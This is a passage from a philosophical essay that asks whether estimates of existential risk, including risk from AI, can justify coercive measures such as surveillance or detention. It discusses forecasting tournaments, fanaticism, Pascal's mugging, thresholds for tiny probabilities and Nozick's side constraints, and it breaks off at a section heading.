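The early estimates were individual judgements. In 2002 Bostrom surveyed possible disasters, from nanotechnology to asteroids, and weighed some indirect evidence, such as the apparent absence of alien civilisations. His "subjective opinion" was that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He set no end date. By 2013 he was describing estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical among people who had studied the question. He added that they relied heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

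In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed one in ten to AI, one in thirty to engineered pandemics and one in a thousand to nuclear war, and warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. His total assumes that people will respond to the danger as it grows, and it would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that concern and spending stayed at present levels. The difference between those two estimates reflects everything humanity might do in response, so it cannot show what any single measure would achieve.

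The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It recruited 169 people, some of them specialists in subjects such as AI and biological weapons, and the rest "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction and of a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. They then spent months trying to persuade each other, with prizes for success.

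According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Hardly anybody changed their mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people may look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon show whether they were right. A later project by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

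The next table applies these figures to the illustrative surveillance programme. It includes only people now alive and excludes any danger the programme creates. On this basis, if the catastrophe would kill everybody, the programme must cut the risk by two percentage points to break even.

| Estimate | Risk | Share of the risk the programme must remove |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom in 2002, no end date | at least 25% | 8% or less |
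| Ord, next hundred years | 1 in 6 | 12% |
| Worried group, AI only, by 2100 | 20% | 10% |
| Tournament experts, by 2100 | 6% | 33% |
| Tournament superforecasters, by 2100 | 1% | impossible |
| Sceptical group, AI only, by 2100 | 0.12% | impossible |

So whether force seems justified can depend on whose forecast is used, and the forecasters' records offer little help in choosing. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad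 by 2025. It did so in July 2025. That is a reason to discount the superforecasters' confidence about AI, though solving olympiad problems is still far from being able to kill everyone.

The wording of a question can affect a risk estimate even more than the choice of forecaster. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that when researchers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The staff member said it probably affected experts and superforecasters less, but nobody had tested this.

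The institute now runs a longer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the panel's forecasts of AI progress, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Averaging the forecasts would therefore hide much of the experts' doubt. In 2026 the panel then asked how likely a disaster is that kills more than 10% of humanity, from any source and from AI alone, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model (the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Forecasting when a restriction will come would help a company plan, but a government deciding whether to impose it needs to know how much safer it would make people.

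Some forecasting researchers have recognised this gap. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* lists getting honest reports about how well safeguards reduce the danger as one of the field's challenges.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore such probabilities when making AI policy. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic.

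Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class, because the industrial revolution and the extinction of animals are poor guides to whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can partly calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technology and politics, so estimates of extinction risk from AI rest on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

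Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record can't make up for a forecaster's lack of a method, because in practice no record could reveal a tendency to exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except that they never give a figure below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% confident of telling which was better.

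This overstates the difficulty, because it has the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under the first rule. The number rises as the probabilities shrink. It would take more than ten million questions about even rarer events to expose a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in a million. A forecasting record might therefore help someone choose between extinction risk estimates of 1% and 20%, if skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to extinction, but not between much smaller estimates.

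Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it and because the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. They say less about possible underestimates, because they think people who want to restrict freedom must justify their estimates.

However, a government that refuses to use a number still has to act as if the danger were large or small. The philosopher Huw Price points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that decision-makers often have only rough and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that looks empty but might contain a hungry lion. A traveller with no statistics on lions still has reason to stay out.

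The same difficulty affects the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. They recommend measures that would help across a range of risk estimates, and reject restrictions on AI development partly because these are "likely to increase x-risk". One reader objected that this is also an uncertain judgement about existential risk. Another raised the deeper problem that AI risk has no baseline. Astronomers can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then estimate what a rocket would achieve. But AI companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Without a clear account of what would happen if the government stayed out, nobody can calculate how much its intervention would add.

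### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Unreliable analysis can also be a reason for greater alarm. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

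Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times higher than the report's estimate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably generous to the report, since Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

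Ord and colleagues apply this to particle colliders, which some people feared might create matter that would consume the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about thirty steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one, far above the risk it was meant to measure. The analysis did contain a flaw, which was discovered five years after the collider started running. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year, so a flaw doesn't always mean that the risk was underestimated. But some physicists have claimed far more certainty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in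 Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one said the odds that a black hole made at the Large Hadron Collider would cause disaster were below 10^-40.

Allowing for the chance that an argument is wrong raises very small risk estimates but does little to support large ones. If an argument for a 20% risk has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the overall estimate falls to 14.3%.

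Advocates of coercion also have to apply the formula to their own measures. Suppose a study finds that a surveillance scheme would cut the risk of extinction by 10^-8 and has only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to permanent tyranny. With the same doubts about the study as in the example above, the chance of tyranny rises to one in a million, a hundred times the cut in extinction risk. The study's estimate of that cut could also be wrong, in either direction. This is a serious problem for the claim that almost any cut in risk is enough to justify coercion, since a cut of 10^-8 is much smaller than the likely errors in any estimate of a measure's side effects.

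### When nobody knows which way a measure points

The possibility that a coercive measure might backfire doesn't by itself defeat the seven-step argument. Suppose a measure lowers the risk by 10^-6 with probability 0.6 and raises it by the same amount with probability 0.4. The expected reduction in risk is 2 × 10^-7. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected gain is two billion lives, or 25 times the harm done by the surveillance programme. The expected gain would still equal the harm if the chance of lowering the risk were only 50.4%.

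But if the chance of lowering the risk were 49%, the same measure would mean an expected loss of 200 million lives, before counting the harm to people now alive. Few people could claim to tell 49% from 50.4% when predicting how surveillance will affect politics for centuries. The result's sensitivity to such small differences is an objection only if a critic can show that people should not simply act on their best guess.

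Hilary Greaves provides part of the case in *Cluelessness* (2016). Every act has unforeseeable consequences, but in simple cases these give us no reason to choose one act over another. Helping somebody across the road may change who meets whom, and so who is born, but we have no reason to think helping is more likely than not helping to produce a future tyrant. Ord and colleagues make a similar point about dropping a pencil. Dropping it could conceivably destroy the world, but so could holding on to it, and the two possibilities cancel out.

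Greaves thinks other cases are more complex. There may be substantial reasons to expect both good and bad long-term effects, with no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Surveillance is a good example. It might catch somebody planning a pandemic, but it might also help a despot survive every rebellion. These effects won't necessarily cancel out.

One response is to replace a single probability with a range, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. Suppose the evidence supports any probability between 0.45 and 0.65 that the measure lowers the risk. With 10^16 future lives at stake, its expected effect ranges from a loss of one billion lives to a gain of three billion. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a rule on which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range. He argues that under this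 rule, people may be unable to say that giving to a highly effective health charity is better than giving to an ordinary one, because the long-term effects of either gift are so unclear.

Applied to coercion, this rule reverses the usual role of large numbers. If only 10^13 future lives were at stake, the surveillance programme would gain at most three million, and its harm of 80 million would clearly make it worse than doing nothing. With 10^16, the range extends far on both sides of zero, and the programme is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. A larger future widens the range, so it never makes an uncertain sign clear.

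The midpoint of the range depends on where somebody set the ends. A defender of the argument can insist on using the midpoint, 0.55, which gives a gain of one billion lives, but moving the lower end from 0.45 to 0.35 would eliminate the gain. A weakness of Mogensen's rule is that it removes the duty to coerce without creating a duty to refrain. A government that imposed surveillance would have done nothing wrong under the rule, so opponents of coercion need another premise.

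They might appeal to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In the classic example, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds thirty red balls and sixty that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red, which has a known one-in-three chance, than on black. Someone equally cautious about coercion might judge each measure by the lowest expected value in its range. For the surveillance measure, that value is minus one billion lives, so the cautious choice is not to adopt it.

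However, this verdict depends on judging coercion by the difference it makes compared with inaction, and on treating inaction as the safe option. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is between 1% and 20% without surveillance, and between 5% and 10% with it. Someone who feared the worst total outcome would choose surveillance, because its highest possible risk is lower. Ambiguity aversion therefore helps the opponents of coercion only when the effects of coercion are harder to estimate than the effects of leaving people free.

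### A higher standard of evidence for force

Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates randomness from ignorance with the example of a six-sided die. An observer who has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, might estimate the chance of a star at one in three. But only one side in six is known to have a star, and as many as four might, since the other three are unseen. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief and 4/6 the Plausibility of a star.

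An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction may have strong evidence, with a Belief of 0.25, or hardly any, with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers would especially help a government considering force. It might reasonably fund research on a plausible danger but require high Belief before imprisoning anyone.

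Price uses a comparison by the philosopher Heather Douglas to show why institutions have different standards. An emergency room admits many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending a real patient home could be fatal. A criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price's slogan, "big bang, low bar", is about when to take a danger seriously, and he uses it to criticise commentators who dismiss the risk from AI. Coercion against catastrophe involves both kinds of mistake, since acting on a false alarm imprisons innocent people and missing a real danger may kill everybody.

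If the criminal standard of proof reflects only the harm done by errors, higher stakes can lower it. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A court should then convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. Bostrom's suspect may be planning to destroy a city of a million people. Suppose that wrongful detention is at most as bad as one death, while wrongful release leads to a million deaths. The same reasoning then permits detention when the probability of such a plan is about one in a million, so a 1% probability is 10,000 times the threshold.

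Courts adjust the standard of proof, though not quite in this way. In 1979 the US Supreme Court allowed states to confine people with serious mental illness on "clear and convincing" evidence, a lower standard than criminal conviction requires. Opponents of preventive detention who want the standard to stay high whatever the stakes must argue that people have a right not to lose their liberty without strong proof against them, which is a moral claim that doubt about forecasts can't establish.

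### Precaution in both directions

Under a precautionary principle, people should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete. In the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that stronger versions of the principle are incoherent. If people must avoid every action that might cause serious harm, they can neither regulate nor leave things alone, since either could cause such harm. The principle seems to give guidance only because its users overlook some of the dangers.

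The US government defended the 2003 invasion of Iraq on precautionary grounds, arguing that waiting for proof of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction would be too dangerous. Inspectors later found no stockpiles, and the war killed well over 100,000 people. Critics could also have appealed to precaution, by pointing to the danger of starting a war on uncertain intelligence.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under conditions adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the outcome that maximin guarantees, and face unacceptable dangers from the other options. Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. This last condition helps answer Bostrom's objection that maximin is useless against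 existential risk. He argues that a cosmic accident could destroy humanity whatever anyone did, so maximin would give people no reason to do anything except enjoy themselves.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has reliable probabilities, that helps satisfy Gardiner's first condition and could make drastic precautions easier to defend. The other conditions are harder for coercive measures to meet. People care a great deal about the liberties they would lose under universal surveillance, and its worst realistic outcome may be permanent tyranny. An airstrike on a data centre might start a nuclear war. A short quarantine fits Gardiner's test much better, because people get their freedom back within weeks even if the danger proves imaginary.

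## Does the argument depend on tiny probabilities?

Even a government that knew exactly how much a measure would cut the risk of extinction might be wrong to act on the figure. A cut of 10^-8 means a one-in-100-million chance that the measure makes the difference between survival and extinction. Otherwise, the government coerces people without changing whether humanity survives.

Philosophers call a willingness to make sacrifices at such odds fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines it as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance of V at that probability is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because V only has to exceed v divided by the probability. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) applies the term to Bostrom's calculations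 about space settlement. On Russell's reading, they imply that reducing existential risk by one in 10^24 is better than saving 100,000 people directly, even though the people left unsaved would almost certainly die for nothing.

### Pascal's wallet and the suspect's liberty

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) illustrates the problem with a dialogue between the mathematician Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger asks for Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with 100. Pascal gives him a one-in-a-thousand chance of keeping his word. The mugger then offers 20,000 livres, which would be a good deal at the same odds, but Pascal thinks he is far less likely to pay 20,000 livres than 100.

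So the mugger claims to have magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal values happy days without limit, counts the two-thousandth as highly as the first, and has no aversion to risk. He puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will use them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10^16 days would make the deal fair. The mugger promises 10^18. Pascal hands over his wallet because the expected gain is 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100 days, and the wallet is worth only one.

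Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, observes that Pascal lowers his estimate of the probability that the mugger will deliver when the mugger offers more money, and that the mugger doesn't object. If Pascal's estimate had kept falling at least as fast as the number of promised days rose, no promise could have tempted him. But this defence works best against somebody who profits by exaggerating. In Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants only a pint of beer and relies on plausible claims about the long-term future and realistic guesses about how everyday actions might affect it.

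An official deciding whether to detain a suspect faces the same kind of calculation. Suppose that detention has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, and that 10^16 future lives are at stake. The expected gain is 10^-9 × 10^16 = 10^7, or 10 million lives. Even if detaining the suspect is as bad as killing him, the seven-step argument implies that the official should detain him. The same conclusion follows for any chance above one in 10^16, the odds that Pascal gave the mugger.

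Counting only people now alive doesn't remove the problem at these odds. Extinction would be as bad for them as the loss of 4 billion lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it is worth four lives, which is more than one. The case for detention depends on future generations only when the chance is below one in 4 billion.

### Thirty reasonable trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to say that the official should ignore such a remote chance. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering trades. Each one multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1% of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with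 less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

A shorter chain leads to the official's case. Suppose she has one team of officers, who could stop an attack that is otherwise certain to kill 50 people. A colleague proposes a different assignment with half the chance of success and three times as many lives at stake, then another that halves the chance and triples the lives at stake again, and so on.

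| Trades | Lives at stake | Chance of saving them | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | certain | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 1 in 2 | 75 |
| 2 | 450 | 1 in 4 | 113 |
| 10 | 3 million | 1 in 1,024 | 2,900 |
| 20 | 174 billion | 1 in a million | 166,000 |
| 30 | 10^16 | 1 in a billion | 9.6 million |

Each trade raises the expected number of lives saved by half. After thirty, the official has left 50 people to die for the one-in-a-billion gamble. If halving the chance seems too great a loss, the steps can be smaller. If each trade lowered the chance by 0.1%, it would take about 20,700 trades to reach one in a billion, and no single trade would seem like a serious loss.

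Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of risky choices must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, every trade in the chain is an improvement and the last assignment is better than the first. On a timid theory, some trade is not an improvement, however many more lives it offers for a tiny loss of probability. On the third kind of theory, "better than" is not transitive, so every trade is an improvement but the last assignment is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this third option. It would be awkward for an official, because if she also thought the first assignment better than the last, a colleague could take her through every trade and back to the first assignment, again and again, with her approval at each step.

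Timidity has strange results, even though it looks sensible. Take a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can modify it to save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred the modification fails and the machine saves 999. A second modification raises the main figure to 100,000 and lowers the other to 998. If the machine works, each change almost certainly multiplies the number of people saved by ten, and at worst reduces it by one. But after a thousand changes, the machine saves nobody if the modification fails, so its chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9%. A theory on which no number of extra lives justifies this small loss of probability must reject at least one of the changes.

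Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite good to any finite good. If an official who reasoned this way gave even a one-in-a-trillion chance to a religion that promises converts eternal bliss, she would have a stronger reason to force people to convert than to protect 10^16 lives by preventing extinction.

### Should anyone trust the feeling that this is absurd?

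Many people reject fanaticism because it seems mad. Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. He argues that since they were wrong to treat 1% as zero, the feeling that one in a billion is as good as zero deserves little weight.

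He adds a dilemma for the official. Suppose she would rather save 50 people for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If she would take that chance, for a large enough number, over saving one person for certain, then her ranking changes when every number is multiplied by 50, though the choice has the same structure. If she wouldn't, and wouldn't take it over even the smallest certain benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there are two almost identical probabilities such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, beats even a trivial benefit at the higher one.

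The first half of the dilemma is easier to accept than Wilkinson allows, because someone may reasonably become more cautious as the stakes grow. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject fanaticism because attitudes to risk can depend on the stakes, and a person with such attitudes has no reason to rank options the same way at every scale. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas. He regards decision theory as a tool that people can set aside when it gives bad results. That may satisfy a private person, but a government that sets decision theory aside for one suspect needs to explain when it will use it again.

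In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney looks for a position between the two camps. He argues that nobody can consistently reject all fanatical trades without giving up some very plausible principle, but he would allow preferences that are neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. The official could then leave the suspect free without making a mistake, and a colleague could detain him without making one either. This position therefore removes the duty to coerce but does not forbid coercion.

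### Ignoring very small chances

The simplest response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it in the past dozen years. Advocates disagree enormously about the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion. The official's one-in-a-billion chance is well below Buffon's threshold but far above Monton's.

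Smith argues that people cannot calculate with unlimited precision, so any sound rule must allow small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that a rule allowing this would need a margin of error too, so if people may ignore probabilities below e, they may also ignore those below 2e, then 3e, and eventually all probabilities.

Monton argues that people live only once. Maximising expected value works over a long run of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect a win at odds of one in a quadrillion. Wilkinson replies that many agents, each making separate decisions, together shape how the world goes, so the long run exists even if no single person lives through it. His reply holds at some odds but not at others. A billion independent decisions, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, would together have a 63% chance of at least one success. At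 one in 10^16, every person alive would have to make more than a million such decisions before humanity could expect a single success.

Another problem with ignoring tiny probabilities is that the verdict then depends on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose the police think there is a 1% chance that a suspect will release a pathogen. They could describe the same risk as a million possible attacks, each in a different place at a different minute, with an average chance of one in 100 million. If they ignore anything below one in a million, they will hold him under the first description and let him go under the second.

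Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends of the list, except to break ties. The million attacks would then count together, because they are all about equally bad. But near the threshold, the repaired rule is stranger than ordinary timidity. Under it, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first probability is just below the threshold and the second is just above it.

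Ignoring tiny probabilities also does not settle how to group decisions. Suppose that 10,000 suspects each have a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world. A government that ignores chances below one in a million would release them all if it considered each suspect separately. If it considered them together, the combined chance would be one in 100,000, and it could lock them all up. Petra Kosonen argues in *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* that discounting small probabilities does not undermine longtermism.

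### A ceiling on value

Expected value theory itself avoids fanaticism if there is a limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If that limit is B lives, a one-in-a-billion chance is worth at most a billionth of B. Detaining the suspect means losing one life, so the limit would stop the official from doing so only if B were no more than a billion.

Such a low ceiling would badly undervalue many of the people now alive. One simple, smooth formula gives n lives the value nB / (n + B), where B is the ceiling. If B is a billion, saving a billion people is worth 500 million, and saving all 8 billion people now alive is worth 889 million. Saving the other 7 billion would therefore add less value than saving the first billion. A ceiling of 10^13 would treat everybody now alive almost equally, but the official's gamble would be worth nearly 10,000 lives, so she would still detain the suspect. That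 ceiling would rule out only gambles with odds of about one in 10^13 or less.

A ceiling can also distort choices that involve no small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that ten billion happy years would take somebody very close to the ceiling. She must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With the ceiling, the first bet is better, because avoiding one extra second of misery counts for more than gaining all the extra happy years.

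Some people prefer to limit utility, a measure of how much outcomes count in risky choices, and leave value unlimited. An official could then agree that 10^16 lives are a million times better than 10^10, yet refuse to run a million times the risk for them. The limit would reflect her caution, but she would make the same choices as if value were limited.

### The rest of the universe

Tarsney has proposed a more permissive rule than expected value theory. It forbids an option only if another stochastically dominates it, meaning that the other gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. If one option gives a 50% chance of saving someone, and another gives a 60% chance of saving the same person, the second dominates the first. Few dispute that people should avoid dominated options.

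Taken alone, neither of the official's options dominates the other. Leaving the suspect free is certain to spare one life, while detaining him gives a better chance of saving a vast number, so the rule seems to let her do either. But the total value of the world also includes everything that has ever happened elsewhere, whose value she doesn't know. When she adds this uncertainty to both options, detention can dominate.

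Suppose her uncertainty follows a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails (a Cauchy distribution), with a 50% chance that the true figure lies within a billion lives of the middle figure. Sparing the suspect raises the chance that the world's total reaches the middle figure by about three in ten billion. Detaining him raises it by about five in ten billion, which is half of one in a billion, because half the time the total would have reached that figure anyway. Detention also gives a better chance of reaching any other total, so the permissive rule now requires it. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that real uncertainty about life on distant planets is wide enough to have this effect at chances of one in a billion, and probably at much smaller ones.

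Wilkinson uses the same mechanism against anyone who rejects fanaticism. If the official's uncertainty concerns the Indus Valley civilisation of over 4,000 years ago, dominance requires her to take the gamble while she remains ignorant. But she knows that if she spent years studying the civilisation and learned exactly what happened, she would refuse the gamble whatever she found. Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to make a choice that any possible discovery would reverse, and concludes that fanaticism is less absurd than rejecting it.

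Russell finds a flaw in the general principles behind such arguments. One of them, separability, holds that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. In one lottery, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The lottery creates two happy lives if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. A second lottery has the same odds but always creates one life fewer, and a third has the same odds as the second. The first lottery is clearly better than either of the others, so by separability two copies of it should be better than the second and third together.

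Russell then ties the lotteries to the same tosses and adds an extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, the second lottery creates one life, and the third creates twice as many as the first, minus one. If it lands tails, the second and third lotteries swap outcomes. The odds of each lottery are unchanged, but the second and third together now always create as many lives as two copies of the first, so they cannot be worse than those two copies. Russell shows that a similar problem affects the principle behind the Indus Valley argument. Restricted versions of both principles still support fanaticism, and he says that he does not know whether fanaticism is true. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), Wilkinson argues that he can justify the premises of a closely related argument despite Russell's objections.

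An official's duty to a suspect should not depend on how many planets she thinks are inhabited. If a theory implies that it does, that seems at least as good a reason to question the theory as to detain the suspect.

### Large dangers, small contributions

Defenders of work on existential risk often reply that the dangers are not remote, since many published estimates of the risk this century are 1% or more. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that the case for working on such dangers is not fundamentally different from the case for voting. Hardly anybody considers voting fanatical, although one vote has perhaps a one-in-60-million chance of deciding an American presidential election.

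Even when a danger is large, any single measure may have only a tiny chance of averting it. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, assumes for the sake of argument that any option for improving the far future has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. His example is a modest donation to a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Such a donation rarely changes what the group does, let alone whether a war happens. Governments can sometimes reduce the risk by much more.

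The next table uses invented figures for several measures against the same danger. The gains are before subtracting any harm that the measures do.

| Measure | Chance of preventing extinction | Expected gain for people now alive | Expected gain with 10^16 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide ban on a technology | 1 in 100 | 40 million lives | 10^14 lives |
| Ban in a country with 1% of the laboratories | 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 10^12 |
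| Closing one laboratory | 1 in 10 million | 400 | 10^9 |
| Detaining one suspect | 1 in a billion | 4 | 10^7 |
| Detaining somebody on a worthless tip | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.00004 | 100 |

Supporting the worldwide ban doesn't require fanaticism, since people insure their houses against risks smaller than one in 100. But the seven-step argument also supports the detention in the bottom row, where the chance is almost zero and the gain is larger than the harm only because of the number of future lives. The charge of fanaticism is most convincing there. Whether it applies to the cases in between depends on where somebody draws the line, and the arguments about thresholds and ceilings show that every line is partly arbitrary.

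Schmidt and Barrett argue that fanaticism is a more serious worry for individuals than for institutions, because institutions are much more likely to make a difference. They compare saving a hundred lives for certain with a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion. The gamble has an expected value of a thousand lives, but taking it looks fanatical. They think individual longtermists may often face choices like this, while institutions largely avoid them. They concede that the worry may still apply to individuals who try to shape institutions. A legislator's single vote for a ban may have almost no chance of deciding whether it passes, even if the ban itself would greatly reduce the risk.

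This is a good defence of institutional longtermism, but it has an ugly implication when the institution coerces people. Suppose there is a 10% risk that one person will destroy humanity, and each of the 8 billion people alive is equally likely to be that person. Detaining one of them at random would cut the risk by one in 80 billion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, the expected gain is 125,000 lives, so the argument supports detaining anyone. An opponent of fanaticism can dismiss a one-in-80-billion chance as too remote to justify taking a person's liberty.

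An opponent who objects to tiny probabilities can't use that objection against a plan to detain half of humanity that would cut the risk by five percentage points. If each detention is as bad as a death, the plan does as much harm as 4 billion deaths, while its benefit to people now alive is equivalent to saving only 200 million lives. Its defenders therefore need to count future generations to justify it, but they don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. The objection thus protects a single suspect or laboratory better than it protects whole populations. It also doesn't rule out universal surveillance or a worldwide halt to AI training, provided that supporters can show that these measures would substantially reduce a substantial risk.

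## Do astronomical stakes override rights?

Anyone who wants to protect whole populations as well as single suspects can appeal to rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick treated rights as side constraints rather than goals. Suppose a mob will kill five people unless the police frame an innocent man. If the goal were to minimize rights violations, the police should frame him, because one violation is better than five. If his right is a side constraint, they may not frame him, even to prevent worse violations by others.

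Nozick's reason is that each person has only one life, and no larger being exists whose gains could make up for losing it. According to Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to political and economic thinkers, he thought people are inviolable because they can shape their lives by an overall plan, which is how they give their lives meaning. Long detention destroys most of that capacity, and compulsory surveillance may restrict it. But extinction would destroy it in everyone, so this reasoning doesn't settle what to do if respecting one person's rights would let everyone die.

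In a footnote, Nozick asked whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avert "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick's chapter for sliding from the claim that constraints hold "to some extent" to the claim that they hold "entirely". The fact that people lead separate lives may show that nobody should sacrifice one person for a small gain in the overall good, but it doesn't show that no gain could be large enough to justify the sacrifice.

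### Rights with a threshold

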